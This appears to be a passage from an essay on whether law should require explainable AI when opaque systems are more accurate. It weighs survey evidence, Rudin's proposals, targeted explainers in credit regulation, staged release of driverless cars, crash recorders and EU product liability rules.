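People wanted explanations most when the stakes were high, but high stakes also made them more willing to give up explanations for accuracy. These answers are compatible, because someone can care a lot about knowing why an AI denied her a vaccine and care even more that it makes the right decision.

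The preference for accuracy was modest. Participants chose a point on a scale between a completely accurate AI that nobody could explain and a completely explainable one that was not at all accurate. In the largest study, the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from indifference, and the stakes had an extremely small effect. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that defining accuracy in terms of "mistakes" may have made it more attractive. Participants considered vaccines, hurricane rescue, insurance claims, hiring and standby seats on flights, but not driving.

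*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision making* reports on citizens' juries, whose members preferred accuracy in healthcare but valued explainability at least as much as accuracy in other fields. They thought explanations could help people improve their future prospects and help correct biased systems. These are good reasons to value explanations in hiring or lending, but they don't help someone whose tumour the system has missed. Neither project asked people how many deaths they would accept in return for an explanation, so a lawmaker can't cite the results as public support for accepting six deaths.

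## Which rules capture the benefit without requiring the less safe system?

A lawmaker who won't accept six extra deaths a year can still make companies explain a lot. The law can require them to report how well interpretable models perform, explain an opaque system where their interests differ from the public's, record what happens before each crash, and pay compensation more readily when their systems are hard to understand. These rules allow the safer car, though some delay its release. None of them deals well with a rare fault, shared by every car, that only someone who understood the system could have found in time.

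### Rudin's two proposals

Rudin's tie-breaker would bar black boxes that an interpretable model can match, and there are good reasons for it. If people make mistakes in 1% of the entries on a form, about 73% of forms with COMPAS's 130 factors will contain at least one. Her three-rule model needs only a few entries, so fewer forms would contain a mistake. Companies still have a reason to prefer the black box, because they can charge for a secret score but can hardly charge for three rules that anyone can copy. She suggests paying developers a lump sum for an interpretable model and releasing it to the public.

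Rudin would put the burden of proof on the company. But a company can't prove that no good interpretable model exists, only that it looked for one. The easiest way around the rule is to look half-heartedly. For example, the company could give its best engineers a year to build the black box and a trainee a week to build the interpretable model. It could also choose a measure on which the black box scores slightly higher. A regulator could publish the test data and give outsiders six months to submit an interpretable model that performs as well, though this would be difficult with confidential medical records.

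The outcome for the two cars depends on who has the burden of proof. Each would have to drive about 144 billion kilometres before anyone could reliably tell from their death rates which was safer. If the opaque car's maker has to prove its advantage first, the tie-breaker effectively bans the car for years, and the company can't collect the evidence while the car is kept off the road. If the regulator has to prove that the explainable car is equally safe, the opaque car can stay on the road. Counting injuries instead of deaths would settle the question much sooner.

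Rudin's weaker proposal, a duty to report the accuracy of interpretable methods, would not require anyone to use a less safe system. Buyers and regulators would learn how much accuracy they would lose by choosing an interpretable model. Rudin expects companies to make a proper attempt at building one because they would fear criticism otherwise, but that depends on critics being able to repeat the test. Companies should also report dangerous errors separately from overall accuracy.

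### When a lender and its regulator want different things

A company may also use an opaque model to pursue aims that the regulator doesn't share. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) treats this as a game between a regulator and a lender. The lender can build a model with hundreds of variables, but the regulator can only understand a summary that uses a few.

1. The regulator chooses the variables for the summary and decides what the summary must look like.
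2. The lender builds the model that suits it best among those that pass.
3. The regulator therefore controls the part of the model that the summary describes, and the lender controls the rest.

The regulator could instead allow only simple models that use those few variables. It would then control the whole model, but the lender would have to ignore everything else it knows about applicants.

One of their examples concerns credit secured on a borrower's home. Applicants with this credit are more likely to repay in good times but less likely to in a downturn. The lender cares mostly about good times and the regulator about downturns. In this illustration, there are four equally large groups of applicants, and the regulator can understand only one variable. The invented numbers in this table give the predicted chance of repayment.

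| Applicant | Regulator's ideal | Lender's ideal | Simple model using past default | Complex model checked on past default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No default, no home credit | 95% | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| No default, home credit | 85% | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| Past default, no home credit | 75% | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Past default, home credit | 55% | 65% | 65% | 60% |

The simple model's predictions are off from the regulator's ideal by 5 or 10 points. If the lender may use a complex model but the regulator checks how it treats past defaults, every prediction is off by 5 points. That is better, but the two sides disagree only about home credit. If the regulator checks that instead, the lender has to lower its predictions for borrowers with home credit by 10 points, and the regulator gets exactly the model it wants. Blattner and colleagues call this a targeted explainer.

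Their general result compares two errors. Let L be the lender's ideal prediction, R the regulator's, and "error" the average squared difference between a quantity and its best summary in the chosen variables. The regulator does better with a complex model and an explanation whenever

error(L − R) < error(R)

In other words, the disagreement has to be easier to summarise than the regulator's ideal model. In the example, home credit summarises the disagreement perfectly, so the left side is zero. Simple models are best when the regulator's ideal model is easier to summarise than the disagreement. For example, a regulator might want lenders to consider little besides income and late payments, while the lender profits from using hundreds of small signs that a borrower is desperate.

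If the two sides agree about the facts and only care about different people, simple models only do harm. For example, a hospital's patients may be older than those that the company selling it a diagnostic model focuses on. A flexible model can be right about both groups, as long as the company's data include patients like the hospital's, while a simple model has to compromise between them.

Blattner and colleagues tested this on about 300,000 American credit card accounts, with 518 variables for each borrower. The regulator wanted similar approval rates for minority and other applicants. The general explanation used the five variables that best predicted repayment, and the targeted one used the five that best predicted whether someone belonged to a minority.

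| Model | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) | Squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, unrestricted | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.00 | 0.1142 |
| Complex, general explanation | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted explanation | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

The targeted explanation almost eliminated the gap, with about 10% less error than the simple model the regulator would have chosen. Its error was still about 10% higher than with no restriction. In a second test, where the regulator was worried about downturns, the targeted explanation again beat the regulator's simple model. This result is weaker because the researchers had to assume which borrowers would default in a downturn.

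This is good evidence against requiring simple models in lending, where regulators often know what they are worried about. It is much weaker evidence for cars, because manufacturers also want to avoid fatal crashes. The worst faults are therefore usually mistakes, and a regulator can't target a mistake that nobody knows about. Some conflicts of interest remain, since passengers pay for quick journeys while pedestrians bear part of the risk. A regulator could ask how closely the car passes cyclists when it is running late, and check the answer in a simulator.

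### Releasing the car in stages

The law could keep an explainability standard but add an equivalence exemption, like the one Tesla used, for any system whose maker proves it is at least as safe as one that meets the standard. Once the opaque car had the exemption, the standard would cause no extra deaths. But the car's maker would need much the same evidence as under Rudin's tie-breaker, and six more people would die each year until the exemption was granted.

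A staged release lets the maker collect that evidence on the road. Suppose the regulator first allows the opaque car to drive 100 million kilometres, 1% of the fleet's yearly distance, and decides in advance to halt the release if there are more than 41 injuries. At the car's rate of 300 injuries per billion kilometres, we would expect about 30. A car as safe as the maker believes would fail this test about one time in 50, and a car twice as dangerous would pass less than 1% of the time. A car only 20% more dangerous would still pass about four times in five, but later stages would be longer and could detect smaller differences.

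Staging also leads to extra deaths. If the opaque car is allowed to cover only a tenth of the distance in its first year and the explainable car covers the rest, 5.4 more people die than if the opaque car had taken over at once. But a shared fault that would have killed 300 people might then kill about 30, so staging reduces expected deaths if the chance of such a disaster in the first year is above 2%. The extra deaths from staging also occur only once, while a mandate keeps causing them for as long as it is in force.

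The EU's cap of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of driverless vehicle is a crude form of staged deployment, but it doesn't rise when a vehicle has a good record. Regulators could also require companies to release software updates in stages. Waymo's school-bus fault spread through its fleet with a new release. If the company had first tried that release on one car in ten for a month, fewer cars would have passed stopped school buses.

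Blattner and colleagues briefly consider fining companies for bad outcomes after release. They point out that this can be slow, that regulators can't easily tell a bad decision from bad luck, and that fines may make companies too cautious. They would combine fines with explanations that a regulator can check before release. They also think that information about outcomes may reduce the need to restrict complex models.

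### Recorders, open files and a simple program that brakes

A recorder lets investigators see what the car's sensors detected and what the car did. If it also stores the full sensor data, they can replay the crash in a simulator, remove the glare or move the pedestrian, and see whether the car brakes. They would learn which conditions mattered, though perhaps not why the network responded to them as it did. Recorders cost money and take up storage space, but they don't make the car less safe.

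Letting independent researchers read the safety file to check the manufacturer's statistics causes no extra deaths either. A regulator could protect any trade secrets the manufacturer may worry about as courts already do, by limiting who can read a document or blacking out parts of it. A family would then not have to rely on the company, or on the authority that approved the car, to learn how well it had been tested.

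The law could also require the simple braking program that a manufacturer might use to support its safety case. The program would brake when the car is about to get too close to an obstacle to stop in time. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² and loses a quarter of a second before reaching full braking force needs about 20 metres to stop. An official who has checked the program knows in advance that the car will not wait until it is too close to stop before braking.

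The program only works if it detects the obstacle, so it should have its own sensor, such as radar, instead of relying on the network's cameras. Even then, the program and the network may both miss the same half-hidden pedestrian. The program may also brake for a plastic bag and cause a rear-end crash. If it prevented three of the opaque car's 30 deaths a year but caused one by braking needlessly, the total would fall to 28. If it caused four, the total would rise to 31. Regulators therefore need to test the program and the network together.

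### Who has to prove what after a crash

An opaque AI system can leave an injured person unable to prove that it was defective. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, shifts much of this problem to the manufacturer without banning opaque systems. It treats software as a product. Claimants must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

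If a claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and, where the cost is proportionate, to present it in a form that is easy to understand. The court must then presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. According to the directive's recitals, which Lexaris reproduces, this includes leaving out a recorder that the law requires.
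- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

A further presumption matters most for opaque systems. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The recitals give the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain "the inner workings of an AI system". She doesn't have to explain why the system's features make her case hard to prove.

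The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions, which could create a bad incentive. Suppose compensation is €3 million per death. The explainable car kills 36 people, but its maker can trace each crash and prove in half of them that the car wasn't defective, so it pays €54 million. The opaque car kills 30, but its maker pays €90 million if it can't rebut any of the presumptions. A company would save money by choosing the more dangerous car. Courts can reduce this risk by accepting other evidence, such as a replay showing that no car could have stopped in time.

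A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so the directive does little to push companies towards the safest system available. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may keep or introduce exceptions to this defence. It usually can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose later from its own software update.

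The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want new AI liability rules, while the centre-right thinks the AI Act is enough, Stanciuc reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026).

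### How negligence law can favour either system

A doctor who uses an AI system faces a different kind of liability, because patients normally have to show that she was negligent. Hacker, Krestel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Explainable AI under contract and tort law* that under German and American law this liability could lead her to choose either the more explainable model or the more accurate one.

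Under one proposed rule, a doctor must choose the explainable model if two models perform equally well. If the opaque model is more accurate, she should use it when general medical knowledge is enough to spot its mistakes. When she needs an explanation to spot them, especially a missed disease, she should use the explainable model. The rule's proponents expect this second situation to be common.

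They require more before a doctor has a duty to use AI at all. The model must consistently outperform people, fit into her normal work and be affordable. They think a model generally has to be explainable to fit into her work, because she must be able to disagree with it for good reasons. So she may be allowed to use an opaque model without being obliged to. They make an exception for a future model that almost never misses a disease, if the hospital has a way to handle disagreements, such as a panel of specialists.

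Their test is sensible, but later evidence suggests it will favour the accurate model more often than they expected. In the *JAMA* trial, heat maps did little to help clinicians resist biased advice. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists found more cancers with a program that didn't explain its scores.

In the earlier screening example, the interpretable model missed 150 cancers and the best opaque one missed 50. If doctors caught none of the opaque model's misses, explanations would have to help them catch more than 100 of the interpretable model's 150 for patients to be better off. A driverless car has nobody to catch its mistakes, so the argument that explanations help people catch errors doesn't apply to it.

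### The two cars under each rule

The table compares each rule with letting the opaque car replace the explainable one immediately.

| Rule | Who learns what | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Tie-breaker | Regulators learn which car is safer | None, or 6 a year if the opaque car's maker has to prove its advantage first |
| Report on interpretable models | Buyers and regulators learn how large the safety gap is | None |
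| Targeted explanation | Regulators learn how the car handles a known conflict of interest | None, unless the restriction makes it drive worse |
| Equivalence exemption | Regulators get evidence of equal safety | 6 a year until the maker has proof |
| Staged release | Regulators learn the crash rate and the common faults | 5.4, in the first year only |
| Recorder | Investigators and families learn what the car detected and did | None |
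| Open safety file | Researchers see the tests and crash data | None |
| Simple braking program | Regulators learn something the car will not do | 2 fewer a year, if it works as in the example |
| Product liability | Claimants get evidence about their own crash | None, unless companies switch to the explainable car |

A sensible combination of these rules would include the report, the recorder, the open file, a well-tested braking program and a short staged release, and it would provide most of what people want from an explanation.

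The remaining problem is a fault that stays hidden until it affects the whole fleet. Suppose a country introduces a new roadworks sign everywhere on the same day, and every opaque car misreads it and moves into the oncoming lane. Staged release wouldn't have revealed the fault, because no car had encountered the sign before. The braking program might detect oncoming traffic too late. Recorders would help only after people had died, and if nobody could have discovered the fault beforehand, the manufacturer might not have to pay.

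If engineers could have found that fault by inspecting an explainable car, a mandate would offer something that none of these rules can.
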